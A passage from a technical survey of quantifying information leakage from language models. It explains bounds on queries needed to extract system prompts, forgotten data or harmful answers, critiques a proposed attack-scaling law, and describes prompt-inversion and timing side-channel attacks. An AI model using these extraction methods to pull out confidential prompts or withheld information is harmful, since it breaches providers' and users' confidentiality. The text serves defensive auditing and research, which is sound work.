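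When an observer collects several replies, the ratios multiply. If each reply meets the condition regardless of the earlier replies, a series of n replies is at most e^(nε) times as likely under one secret as under another, so it leaks at most 1.44nε bits. The table shows this limit for a random four-digit PIN, which an observer without any replies would guess with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

| ε | Most that one reply can leak | Most that 100 replies can leak | Highest chance of guessing the PIN after 100 replies |
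|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0014 bits | 0.14 bits | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 bits | 1.4 bits | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 bits | 7.2 bits | 148 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 bits | 14.4 bits | no limit |

With ε = 0.1, the bound after 100 replies exceeds the 13.3 bits in the PIN and no longer guarantees anything. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every reply favours the same secret as strongly as the condition allows. In practice, some replies favour a wrong secret, so the evidence builds up more slowly. Shannon leakage, which averages over replies, is at most about 0.72ε² bits per reply when ε is small. For ε = 0.1, this is at most about 0.72 bits over 100 replies.

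Adding up the leakage of single replies can also underestimate the total if the replies depend on one another. Suppose the secret is one bit. The first reply is a random bit, and the second repeats that bit if the secret is 0 and flips it if the secret is 1. Each reply on its own is a fair coin toss and leaks nothing, but together they reveal the secret. A chatbot's replies within a conversation can depend on one another this way because the model's input includes its earlier replies. Replies from separate conversations usually don't, since each has fresh sampling noise.

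So far the secret has been fixed, so the total leakage can never exceed the information it contains. Some systems, however, keep receiving new confidential data. Mestel proved that when such a system has no randomness and a finite number of internal states, its total leakage grows either logarithmically or linearly with the number of rounds, never at a rate in between. A system that reveals only the round in which some event took place has about 1,000 possible outputs after 1,000 rounds, so it leaks about 10 bits. One that reveals a new secret bit in every round leaks 1,000 bits over the same period. Mestel regards logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous, and gives an efficient procedure for telling which kind a system has.

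### A limit on harmful answers

Glukhov and colleagues apply this kind of accounting to a language model that contains information its provider wants to withhold, such as how to make a dangerous substance. Their measure resembles Shannon leakage but counts only changes in the observer's belief in the forbidden answers, because the provider doesn't mind if the observer becomes more confident of a permissible one.

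Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a defence limits this leakage to b bits per reply, k replies leak at most kb bits plus a term for the dependence between replies. The extra term is zero if the replies are independent given the observer's starting beliefs. In the example with the flipped bit, b would be zero and the extra term would account for the entire leak.

They also construct a defence that keeps average leakage within a chosen limit b. It shows the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. They set t to b divided by the most that any single reply could leak. If blanks are useless to ordinary users, the model's usefulness also falls to a fraction t of what it was.

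Applying this defence to a PIN shows how little a limit on average leakage guarantees. If the real reply states the PIN, it leaks 13.3 bits, so a limit of 0.1 bits per reply means showing the real reply about once in 133 times. That makes the chatbot almost useless, yet there is still a 53% chance that the PIN appears at least once in 100 replies. The expected leakage over those replies is about 7 bits, below the permitted 10, even though the observer probably knows the whole PIN. The defence also requires the provider to know the most that any reply could leak, for every question and every prior belief it wants to guard against, which nobody can calculate for a language model.

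### Questions that depend on earlier answers

An observer can use each answer to choose the next question. Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, compare this adaptive questioning with working through a fixed list. In their most extreme example, one of N envelopes contains a secret bit, and each of the others contains a note identifying that envelope. An adaptive observer follows the note in the first envelope and learns the secret after opening at most two. An observer who ignores the notes may have to open N − 1 envelopes.

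Adaptive questioning has less of an advantage when there are few possible questions. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that if an adaptive plan uses at most l questions from a set of q, a fixed list containing each of the q questions l times leaks at least as much. The fixed list contains every question the adaptive plan could use, including repeats, and the extra answers can't make the observer less informed on average. If the answers contain no randomness, asking each question once is enough.

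The example is a hospital table with ten patients. The observer wants to know which row belongs to a particular person, and can ask for that person's postcode, age or discharge date. One adaptive plan of two questions leaks 2.45 of the 3.32 bits. Asking all three questions in a fixed order leaks 2.92 bits. The observer can't learn the remaining 0.4 bits, because two pairs of patients match on all three details.

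A chatbot accepts too many prompts to list, and finding one that reveals the secret can be the hardest part. Boreale and Pampaloni consider a system that returns a secret bit if the question satisfies some logical formula, and returns 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any question leaks anything is then as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that. An auditor faces a similar search if a hidden objective affects only the replies to a narrow set of prompts.

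When the number of questions is unlimited, adaptive and fixed questioning have the same maximum leakage. The observer eventually learns the secret, except that it can't distinguish between secrets that give identical probabilities for every reply to every question. If the reply probabilities differ even slightly between every pair of the 10,000 PINs, enough questions will reveal the PIN. Lowering the leakage per reply only delays this, so the defender needs to know how long the delay is.

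### The fewest questions that could be enough

Fano's inequality gives a minimum. Suppose there are K equally likely secrets, and after N replies the observer names the right one except with a small probability δ. Consider how much information would still be needed to identify the secret for certain. Saying whether the guess is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability δ, naming the secret takes at most another log₂ K bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + δ log₂ K. The observer started with log₂ K bits of uncertainty, so the replies must have leaked at least (1 − δ) log₂ K − 1 bits. If no reply leaks more than I bits, then

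N ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ K − 1) / I.

To identify a four-digit PIN with an error rate of 1%, an observer needs at least 0.99 × 13.29 − 1, or 12.16 bits. That takes at least 13 replies if each leaks 1 bit, 122 if each leaks 0.1 bits, and 1,216 if each leaks 0.01 bits.

If the observer chooses questions based on earlier replies, the per-question leakage I has to be a Shannon capacity, the maximum over all priors. A question that only separates the PINs 4071 and 4072 leaks almost nothing at first, but it leaks a full bit to someone who has already narrowed the PIN down to those two. A figure measured under the original prior can therefore be too low for later questions. For a fixed list of questions with independent replies, measuring I under the original prior is enough.

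The formula is least helpful to a defender who wants to rule out even a small chance of success. For an observer who is content with a 1% chance of naming the PIN, δ is 0.99 and the minimum comes out negative. Min-capacity gives a more useful limit here. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, of min-entropy leakage. If replies satisfy the similarity condition with ε = 0.01, no observer can reach that chance with fewer than 461 replies. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar, 2023) derives limits on an observer's accuracy from many measures, including maximal leakage. These limits hold for any method of decoding, and how they change with the number of samples depends on the measure used.

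Auditors can use the same minimum to recognise an audit that is too short to work. An audit that meets the minimum may still be too short, because its questions may leak much less than I.

The formula also gives a negative number when there are only two possible secrets, such as whether a model has a particular objective. Keeping the exact entropy instead of rounding it up to 1 bit solves this. For two equally likely secrets,

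N ≥ (1 − h(δ)) / I, where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

At an error rate of 1% this is about 0.92 / I.

### A proposed law for attacks on language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a simpler rule. They claim that an attacker who will accept an error rate of δ needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/δ) / I

queries, where I is the Shannon leakage per query. The rule would apply to any hidden property of a model, however many values it could have. Kaneko and Baldwin suggest that providers use it to decide how much of a model's output to show and how many queries to allow.

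They tested it on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2, Llama 4 Maverick, and Llama 4 Scout. The attacks were meant to extract a system prompt, obtain a harmful answer, or recover an article that they had made the model forget. An attack on a system prompt or article counted as successful if the recovered text was at least 80% similar to the original by a standard measure of overlap. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

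In the four disclosure settings, the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with token probabilities, the answer with the model's written reasoning, or all three. An attacker who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Adding token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage per query on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, the points should lie on a line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, which revised each query based on the previous replies, the average slope for each model was between −1.03 and −0.97. Kaneko and Baldwin report that none of the seven differed significantly from −1, although their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for one of the DeepSeek-R1 tests, below the usual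 threshold of 0.05. For attacks that only paraphrased the same request repeatedly, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. These attacks did not use the extra information, so revealing more of it could hardly have helped them.

The result supports a scaling law in which doubling the leakage roughly halves the number of queries that an adaptive attack needs. There is reason for caution, because the leakage figures are estimates from trained neural networks, which can be far from the true values. Also, the theorem concerns a fixed secret that the attacker gradually identifies, whereas the experiment counted attempts until one succeeded. For harmful requests, there may be no hidden value to identify, and the attacker may only need to find a wording that works.

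Kaneko and Baldwin also found that making replies less random, for example by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, reduced the estimated leakage and increased the number of queries. Depending on the secret, though, less randomness can also increase leakage. Suppose a model says "Sure" 60% of the time under one secret and 40% under another. If it always picks the likelier opening at temperature zero, it will always say "Sure" under the first secret and never under the second, and the leakage will rise from 0.029 bits to one bit. If the two chances were 90% and 60%, it would say "Sure" under both secrets and the opening would leak nothing.

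### Why the law is not a minimum

The formula does not give a guaranteed minimum number of queries. Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss and the model states the result in its first reply. The leakage is 1 bit per query, and one query identifies the secret with certainty. For an error rate of 1 in 1,024, however, the formula gives log₂ 1,024, or ten queries, which would mean extracting 10 bits from a secret that contains only 1.

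The error is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality implies that the total leakage must be at least the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/δ), so the leakage must be at least the initial uncertainty minus log₂(1/δ). They instead conclude that it must be at least log₂(1/δ). For a 1-bit secret and a small error rate, the correct bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the leakage.

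The paper's second derivation, for secrets with many possible values, does work if there are enough values. At an error rate of 1%, the formula follows from Fano's inequality if there are at least about 210 equally likely secrets. For a four-digit PIN, the formula therefore gives a valid lower bound of 6.64 bits of leakage, which is weaker than the 12.16 bits from Fano's inequality.

The formula also fails for weak leaks of a yes/no secret. Suppose each reply points to the right answer 55% of the time and the wrong one 45%. Each reply then leaks 0.0072 bits, and the formula requires about 920 replies for an error rate of 1%. An observer who takes the majority answer from a fixed number of replies needs only about 540.

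A sequential test needs even fewer replies, about 225 on average. The observer keeps a running count and stops as soon as one answer is far enough ahead. Each reply changes the odds by a factor of 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22, so a lead of 23 brings them to about 100 to 1. The test ends early when the replies happen to agree, but an unlucky run can take much longer than the average.

Kaneko and Baldwin use the same test to argue that an attacker can match their minimum number of replies. The test's speed depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average number of bits by which a reply shifts the odds towards the truth. They state that this divergence is between one and two times the leakage I, but for the 55:45 leak it is 0.029 bits, about four times I. The sequential test therefore needs only about a quarter of the replies their formula gives.

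The table compares the formula with what observers actually need for a yes/no secret at an error rate of 1%.

| How often a reply points to the truth | Leakage per reply | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Sequential test, on average | Majority vote | Kaneko and Baldwin's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 2 | 3.7 | 5 | 13 |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 32 | 59 | about 130 | 229 |
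| 55% | 0.0072 bits | 128 | 225 | about 540 | about 920 |
| 51% | 0.00029 bits | about 3,200 | about 5,600 | about 13,500 | about 23,000 |

Between the last two rows, leakage falls by a factor of 25 and every count rises by about the same factor. All four columns would therefore give a slope close to −1 for weak leaks, even though the largest count in each row is about seven times the smallest. A slope of −1 confirms that the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, but it doesn't determine the constant of proportionality. Kaneko and Baldwin also found that no adaptive attack beat their formula, but the attacks may just have been inefficient, since the table shows that a better observer could beat it.

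Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the formula as a minimum. *Spore* (2026), which presents a method for extracting private information from language models, uses it to analyse how many queries an attacker needs. The mistake matters most to a provider who uses the formula to set a query limit. For the 55:45 leak, such a provider might allow 800 queries and expect the attacker's error rate to stay above 1%, even though the attacker could reach 1% by taking a majority vote over 540 replies.

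## What samples of output can and cannot establish

Every limit on the number of queries depends on how much each reply leaks, which researchers have to estimate from a finite number of replies. For free text, samples can show that at least a certain amount leaks, but they can rarely show that no more does.

### Counting how often each reply occurs

The most direct method is to run the model many times with each secret, count how often each reply appears, and use these frequencies as the entries of the channel's table. This works when there are few possible replies.

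*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) provides an interval that holds for any distribution and any number of samples. The method first bounds how far the observed frequencies are likely to be from the true ones, then how much that difference could change the mutual information. In one example, a channel transmits a random bit and flips it 10% of the time, so the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. With 100,000 samples, the simplest 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 0.69 bits. A refined version that makes more use of the observed frequencies runs from 0.516 to 0.551 bits. In a second example, the true value is only 0.105 bits, and the simplest interval includes zero.

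Both examples have only four table entries. With two secrets and 10,000 possible replies, the same method would need about 246 million samples to estimate the frequencies just as closely.

Counting how often each reply occurs does not work for free text. Suppose a researcher collects 500 replies for each of two equally likely secrets, and all 1,000 replies are different. Every reply then appears under only one secret, so the leakage estimated from the frequencies is a full bit, as if each reply identified its secret. The estimate would be the same even if the secret had no effect on the replies.

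Testing on new replies avoids this error, but then counting tends to miss leaks. If a reply didn't occur in the first batch, the observer has no counts linking it to a secret and can only guess the secret that was most likely from the start.

### Learning from similar outputs

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, avoid this problem by using outputs that resemble the new one. They estimate the Bayes risk, which is the lowest error rate any observer could achieve when guessing the secret. It equals 1 − V(S|O), so min-entropy leakage can be calculated directly from it.

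The simplest method guesses that a new output came from the same secret as the closest earlier output. A variant takes a vote among several of the closest earlier outputs, with the number of votes growing more slowly than the sample. As the sample grows without limit, the variant's error rate approaches the Bayes risk. The simplest method's error rate does too if there are finitely many possible outputs.

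The table shows how many samples each method needed before its estimate was close to the true value. The required closeness differs between rows, so the counts can only be compared within a row.

| System | Counting frequencies | Closest output | Vote among close outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, each output a secret plus noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| 100 secrets, 100 outputs, random channel | 10,070 | 10,070 | 10,070 |
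| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, adjacent outputs from opposite secrets | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

In the first system, similar outputs usually come from the same secret, so similarity is very helpful. Cherubin and colleagues designed the last system to make similarity misleading, and the voting method did worse than random guessing over part of the range. They point out that no method can be fastest for every system or guarantee a level of accuracy after a given number of samples. They recommend running several methods and keeping the one that converges first.

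For text, the result depends heavily on how the researcher measures similarity between replies. A measure that compares their meanings would miss a leak that appeared only in the punctuation.

### Why a decoder gives a lower bound

A researcher can train a neural network, called a decoder, to predict the secret from the reply. The decoder may memorise its training examples, so the researcher scores it on replies not used in training. For each of these replies o, the decoder gives every possible secret s a probability q(s|o), and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave the true secret. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy.

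Let p(s|o) be the correct probability of each secret given the reply. The cross-entropy then splits into two parts:

average of −log₂ q(s|o) = average of −log₂ p(s|o) + average of log₂ [p(s|o) / q(s|o)].

The first part is H(S|O), the uncertainty that really remains. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy is therefore at least H(S|O), which gives

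I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) credit this bound to Barber and Agakov in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, and note that using it requires knowing H(S). A researcher who plants the secrets knows H(S) because they chose the secrets' probabilities.

In the example with four code words, H(S) is 2 bits, and the correct probabilities after "Sure" are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Suppose a decoder instead gives 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1 after "Sure", and the same numbers in reverse order after "Of course". Its cross-entropy is 1.66 bits, so the leakage must be at least 0.34 bits. The true leakage is 0.5 bits.

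An overconfident decoder might assign the four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. Its cross-entropy is 2.40 bits, so the bound is −0.40 bits, which doesn't establish any leak. But the decoder still picks the most likely word every time and is right half the time. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy implies a leak of at least 0.21 bits. It is therefore worth calculating a separate bound from each of accuracy and cross-entropy.

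The score also has sampling error. Suppose a decoder correctly identifies 78 of 100 held-out secrets, each of which had two equally likely values. With 95% confidence, its true accuracy is at least 70%, which means at least 0.49 bits of min-entropy leakage or 0.12 bits of Shannon leakage. If it identifies 780 of 1,000, these leakage bounds rise to about 0.60 and 0.20 bits.

### Using a floor as a ceiling

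A decoder's bound differs from the true leakage by the Kullback–Leibler term, and the decoder's score doesn't show how large that term is. A decoder's failure therefore doesn't rule out a leak.

Underestimating the leak matters when someone divides by the estimate to get a minimum number of queries. At 0.1 bits per reply, identifying a four-digit PIN with a 1% error rate takes at least 122 replies. If the provider's decoder finds only 0.02 of those 0.1 bits, the calculated minimum is 608. A provider who then allowed 500 queries would believe the PIN was safe, although the correct minimum is 122.

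Kaneko and Baldwin divide by the largest of three estimates, all intended as lower bounds, and call this choice conservative. But a lower bound can understate leakage, so a provider relying on it could set a query limit that is too high.

A ceiling is possible for someone who can calculate the probability of each reply under each secret, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did using the model's weights. Poole and colleagues show that if q(o) is any guess at the overall probabilities of the replies, then

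I(S;O) ≤ average of log₂ [p(o|s) / q(o)].

In the code-word example, "Sure" has an overall probability of 50%. Guessing 60% instead would give a ceiling of 0.53 bits, close to the true 0.5. If there are few enough secrets to try them all, averaging p(o|s) over them gives the correct overall probabilities, leaving only sampling error. The ceiling still applies only to the prompts tested, and an auditor who can see only outputs can't calculate it.

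### Comparing real and shuffled pairs

Kaneko and Baldwin's three estimators, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, each train a neural network, called a critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. A real pair is a secret and a reply the model wrote while holding it. A shuffled pair combines a secret with a reply from an unrelated run. If the secret has no effect on the replies, the two kinds of pair look the same.

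The critic gives each pair a score f. In nats, two of the estimates are

NWJ = (average of f over real pairs) − (average of e^(f−1) over shuffled pairs)

MINE = (average of f over real pairs) − ln (average of e^f over shuffled pairs).

Both estimates can exceed the true mutual information when their averages are taken from samples, because a few very rare pairs may dominate the average of an exponential. This cannot happen with exact averages, however bad the critic is.

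Suppose a model always reveals the random four-digit PIN given in its prompt, which leaks 13.3 bits. A shuffled pair contains a matching PIN and reply with probability 1 in 10,000. The ideal critic for NWJ makes the exponential term 10,000 for a match and 0 otherwise, so its exact average is 1. But about 99% of samples of 128 shuffled pairs contain no match, so the sample average is 0 and the estimate is 14.7 bits, more than the PIN contains. Most of the remaining samples contain one match, which makes the estimate −98 bits.

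Song and Ermon (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that, with an ideal critic and n shuffled pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimator is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats. When n is large, the variance of the MINE estimator grows with I in the same way. This is less of a problem for weak leaks. For a leak of 0.1 bits and 128 pairs, the formula gives a standard deviation of at least 0.03 bits.

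InfoNCE is steadier but usually too low. Its critic is given a reply and K candidate secrets and must pick the real one, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With 128 candidates, the estimate for the PIN's 13.3 bits would be at most 7. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that the estimate is too low even when log₂ K is at least the true value. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. They conclude that it isn't a valid estimator of mutual information. Their alternative, which adds cases in which none of the candidates is real, was more accurate in their tests but doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

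Song and Ermon also propose three checks that any estimator should pass. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when the data is processed, and should double for two independent copies of the same pair. None of the estimators they considered passed all three on images. *MIST* (2025), a newer estimator trained with supervised learning, approximately passes the first check but fails the other two. An estimator that fails the doubling check is a poor basis for adding up leakage over many conversations.

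### What no method can certify

Better estimators can't remove every difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N sampled pairs and returns a number. Suppose that for every possible distribution, the number is a correct lower bound on the mutual information at least 99% of the time. They prove that if N is at least 50, the number will be no more than

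2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, however large the true mutual information is.

With 10,000 samples, the most one can certify is about 34 bits, and with a million it is about 47. Doubling the number of samples adds only 2 bits, so certifying 128 bits in this way would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples.

Suppose a chatbot receives a new key in each of 100 sessions and always prints it, and all 100 keys are different. The keys could come from all 2¹²⁸ possible keys or from an unknown list of a million. A sample of 100 from a list of a million contains no repeats 99.5% of the time, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart. If there are only a million keys, the leakage can't exceed log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. An observer who has to be right in both cases therefore can't claim that more than about 20 bits leak, even when the chatbot leaks 128.

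The proof generalises this example. For any distribution with very many rare values, McAllester and Stratos construct another with at most a fixed multiple of N² values, whose samples almost always show the same pattern of repeats. The second distribution has low entropy, and mutual information can't exceed entropy.

A researcher who generated the keys isn't bound by this limit, because they know there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Suppose a decoder copies the key from the reply and is right in all 100 sessions. With 95% confidence, its true accuracy is at least 97%, and Fano's inequality then gives a leakage of at least 123 bits. The theorem matters more when the observer has to infer the range of possible secrets from the samples, as with confidential instructions from an unknown source.

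McAllester and Stratos also compared estimators on artificial data with a true mutual information of 106 nats, using 128 samples at each training step. InfoNCE gave 4.85 nats, MINE 35 and NWJ 50, even with settings chosen to bring each as close to the truth as possible. Their own method, which gave 104, trains one model to predict a text alone and another to predict it from a related text, then subtracts the second cross-entropy from the first. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference between them can be above or below the true mutual information.

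In a check on news articles, this method gave 120 bits for related pairs and −2.4 bits for randomly shuffled pairs, which should give zero. An error of that size is small relative to 120 bits, but it would hide a leak of 0.1 bits.

### A ceiling for one fixed test

Samples can give an upper bound on the chance that a reply to a particular prompt discloses the secret, which is a narrower measure than leakage. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) generate many replies to the same prompt and use a fixed test to decide whether each one discloses the information. They then apply the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for the highest underlying rate consistent with the number of disclosures observed.

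If none of 1,024 replies discloses the secret, the chance that the next one does is at most 0.29%, with 95% confidence. That may still be too high for a password. A chatbot that states its PIN once per thousand replies on average would produce 1,024 replies without it 36% of the time.

For tests that score how much of the secret a reply contains, Scholten and colleagues use a different bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It gives an upper limit on the chance that a reply exceeds any chosen score, but this limit is looser. With 1,024 replies and 95% confidence, the limit can't be lower than 3.8%, even if every reply scores zero.

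They applied the first bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten everything when it always chose the most likely token, but it still produced correct answers when it sampled tokens at random, as deployed models usually do. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance of disclosure was above 10%. The actual chance may be lower than the bound, but the correct answers show that the model still had the information.

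These guarantees cover only disclosure, so they would miss a leak like the one in the PIN experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Scholten and colleagues also note that their method covers only fixed inputs, so it can't rule out disclosure on untested prompts.

### Information that a particular reader can use

Shannon leakage assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose a model encrypts a 128-bit secret with a public-key method such as RSA and prints the result. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting requires a private key. A real reader without the private key learns practically nothing from the encrypted text, but by Shannon's measure the text leaks all 128 bits, because this observer could encrypt every possible secret until one matched.

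Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that distinguishes these readers. The analyst first chooses a class V of decoders, such as all networks of a certain size. H_V(S|O) is the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder in V can achieve when it sees the output, and H_V(S) is the lowest it can achieve without the output. The usable information is

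I_V(O → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|O).

For the encrypted secret, usable information is almost zero if V contains only decoders that can't break the encryption, and 128 bits if V includes one with the private key. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals Shannon leakage.

Processing the output can increase usable information but not Shannon leakage. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no Shannon information, but it lets an ordinary reader understand the message. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure of usable information to compare readers who know a hidden code with readers who don't.

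Usable information is also easier to estimate. If a single decoder never gives any secret a probability below 1%, its penalty on each reply is at most 6.64 bits, so the average penalty converges quickly. With 10,000 held-out replies, a standard formula puts the true cross-entropy within 0.09 bits of the measured one, with 95% confidence. Xu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the best decoder in a class. The margin of error is wider for more flexible classes and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of replies.

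This guarantee works in both directions, so it can put a ceiling on what readers in the class can learn. But it assumes the researcher has found the decoder in V that best fits the samples. That is realistic for some simple statistical models, but training a large neural network may not find the best decoder. The ceiling also doesn't apply to readers outside the class, such as someone with the private key or a more capable model released the following year.

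### Misleading experiments

A confidence bound is valid only if the auditor chose the prompt and decoder before seeing the test results. Suppose an auditor tries 200 prompts on a model that leaks nothing, and a decoder guesses a yes/no secret from each of 100 replies per prompt. There is a 70% chance that the decoder guesses at least 63 right on one or more prompts. If the auditor considered only one such prompt, 63 correct guesses would give 95% confidence that the decoder's accuracy is at least 54%, and the auditor would report a leak that doesn't exist. The simplest remedy is to collect new replies to the highest-scoring prompt and score the decoder only on those. Alternatively, the auditor can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 200 prompts, so that the decoder must guess at least 68 right on a prompt for the result to count as evidence.

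Using the same secrets for training and testing can overstate how well a decoder works on other secrets. Suppose a researcher chooses 50 of the 10,000 possible PINs, collects many replies for each, and splits each PIN's replies between the training and test sets. A decoder can do well by learning how the model writes with each of those 50 prompts. This is real leakage to an observer who knows that the PIN is one of the 50, but it is at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and what the decoder learned may not help with the other 9,950 PINs. A decoder meant to recover any PIN needs to be tested on PINs that were not in its training data.

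The model may also change during the experiment. Cherubin and colleagues assume that the system stays the same over time, but companies update commercial models. If a researcher collects all the replies for one secret on Monday and all those for another on Tuesday, and the company updates the model overnight, a decoder may detect the update rather than the secret. Randomly reassigning the secrets to the replies wouldn't expose this mistake, because it would break the replies' link to the date along with their link to the secret. The researcher can avoid the mistake by alternating between secrets throughout the experiment, or detect it by collecting replies for the same secret on both days and checking whether a decoder can tell which day they came from.

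An update to the model between training and testing the decoder has the opposite effect. The decoder relies on patterns that the new version no longer produces, so its score drops even if the new version leaks just as much.

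## Timing, length and token probabilities as outputs

A leakage figure covers only the observables that went into it. The estimates so far have mostly counted text, but someone who uses or intercepts a chatbot service may also see how quickly a reply arrives, how large its encrypted packets are, or how probable each token was. If O is the text and T is anything else the observer sees, then

I(S;O,T) = I(S;O) + I(S;T|O).

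The last term measures what T reveals to someone who has already read the text. It can't be negative, so an extra observable never lowers the leakage. An extra observable never lowers min-entropy leakage or g-leakage either, because an observer can always ignore T.

A trained decoder can do worse when it is given more measurements. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic between users and language models, and trained a classifier to tell which of six kinds of request a user had made. The classifier was right 67.4% of the time using measurements of the reply alone, but 65.1% of the time using measurements of both the request and the reply. Adding measurements can't remove information, so the classifier must have used them badly.

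### Sorting keys by running time

Cryptographers have long studied side channels, which are observable properties of a device, such as its running time or power use, that depend on a secret key. Köpf and Basin (2007), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, treat each measurement as sorting the possible keys into groups, where all the keys in a group would give the same measurement for that input. The observer learns which group contains the key, then chooses another input to split that group further. The model gives the observer's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of measurements.

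The login page's PIN check leaked about 0.0015 bits per guess, counting only the answer, "right" or "wrong". Suppose the check compares digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer for each correct digit. The response time for a guess of 0000 then sorts the 10,000 PINs into five groups.

| Leading digits that match | PINs in the group | Probability | Uncertainty that remains |
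|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 0.9 | 13.14 bits |
| One | 900 | 0.09 | 9.81 bits |
| Two | 90 | 0.009 | 6.49 bits |
| Three | 9 | 0.0009 | 3.17 bits |
| Four | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty is 12.77 bits, so the guess leaks 0.52 bits, about 350 times as much as the answer alone. The attacker can also find the PIN one digit at a time, with at most nine wrong guesses per digit. This means 37 tries are always enough, compared with up to 10,000 without the timing.

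Encryption software often protects itself by blinding, or scrambling each message with a fresh random number before processing it and reversing the scrambling afterwards. The running time then depends on a number that the attacker neither chooses nor knows. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, found that blinding slows the leak but enough measurements still reveal the whole secret.

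*Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) proves limits on the min-entropy leakage from a blinded system. Such a limit can be low because blinding makes repeated measurements independent draws from the same distribution. Their order therefore carries no information about the key, and only the number of times each running time occurred matters. If the device also rounds every running time up to one of two values, n measurements can produce only n + 1 different counts, so the leakage is at most log₂(n + 1) bits. A million measurements then leak at most about 20 bits, whereas without blinding each measurement could leak a full bit.

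The same limit applies to a chatbot that answers one fixed yes/no question in n separate conversations. An observer who can vary the question isn't bound by this limit, because each new question has its own count.

### Token probabilities

Some services return token probabilities along with the text, which removes the sampling noise that normally hides a weak dependence on a secret. For the yes/no secret with a 55:45 leak, a majority vote needed about 540 replies to reach a 1% error rate, but an observer who could see whether the probability was 55% or 45% would need only one reply.

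*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that hidden prompts can be reconstructed from a model's next-token probabilities. After any prompt, Llama 2 assigns a probability to each of 32,000 possible next tokens. When the researchers replaced one word near the start of a passage with a synonym, these probabilities still differed slightly much later in the text. They then trained a decoder on about 2.3 million prompts. Given a single set of next-token probabilities from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the decoder reconstructed 23% of unseen prompts word for word.

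A decoder given only sampled text reconstructed none of the prompts exactly, but it recovered much of their wording. It scored 65% on a measure of token overlap, compared with 76% for the decoder given probabilities. Counting only exact matches therefore greatly understates how much the text revealed about the prompts.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities at up to 64 successive tokens, because parts of a prompt may not affect the reply until later. This raised exact recovery of prompts to 51%. They also proved that the probabilities are highly redundant. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 of the 100,277 values would contain all the information.

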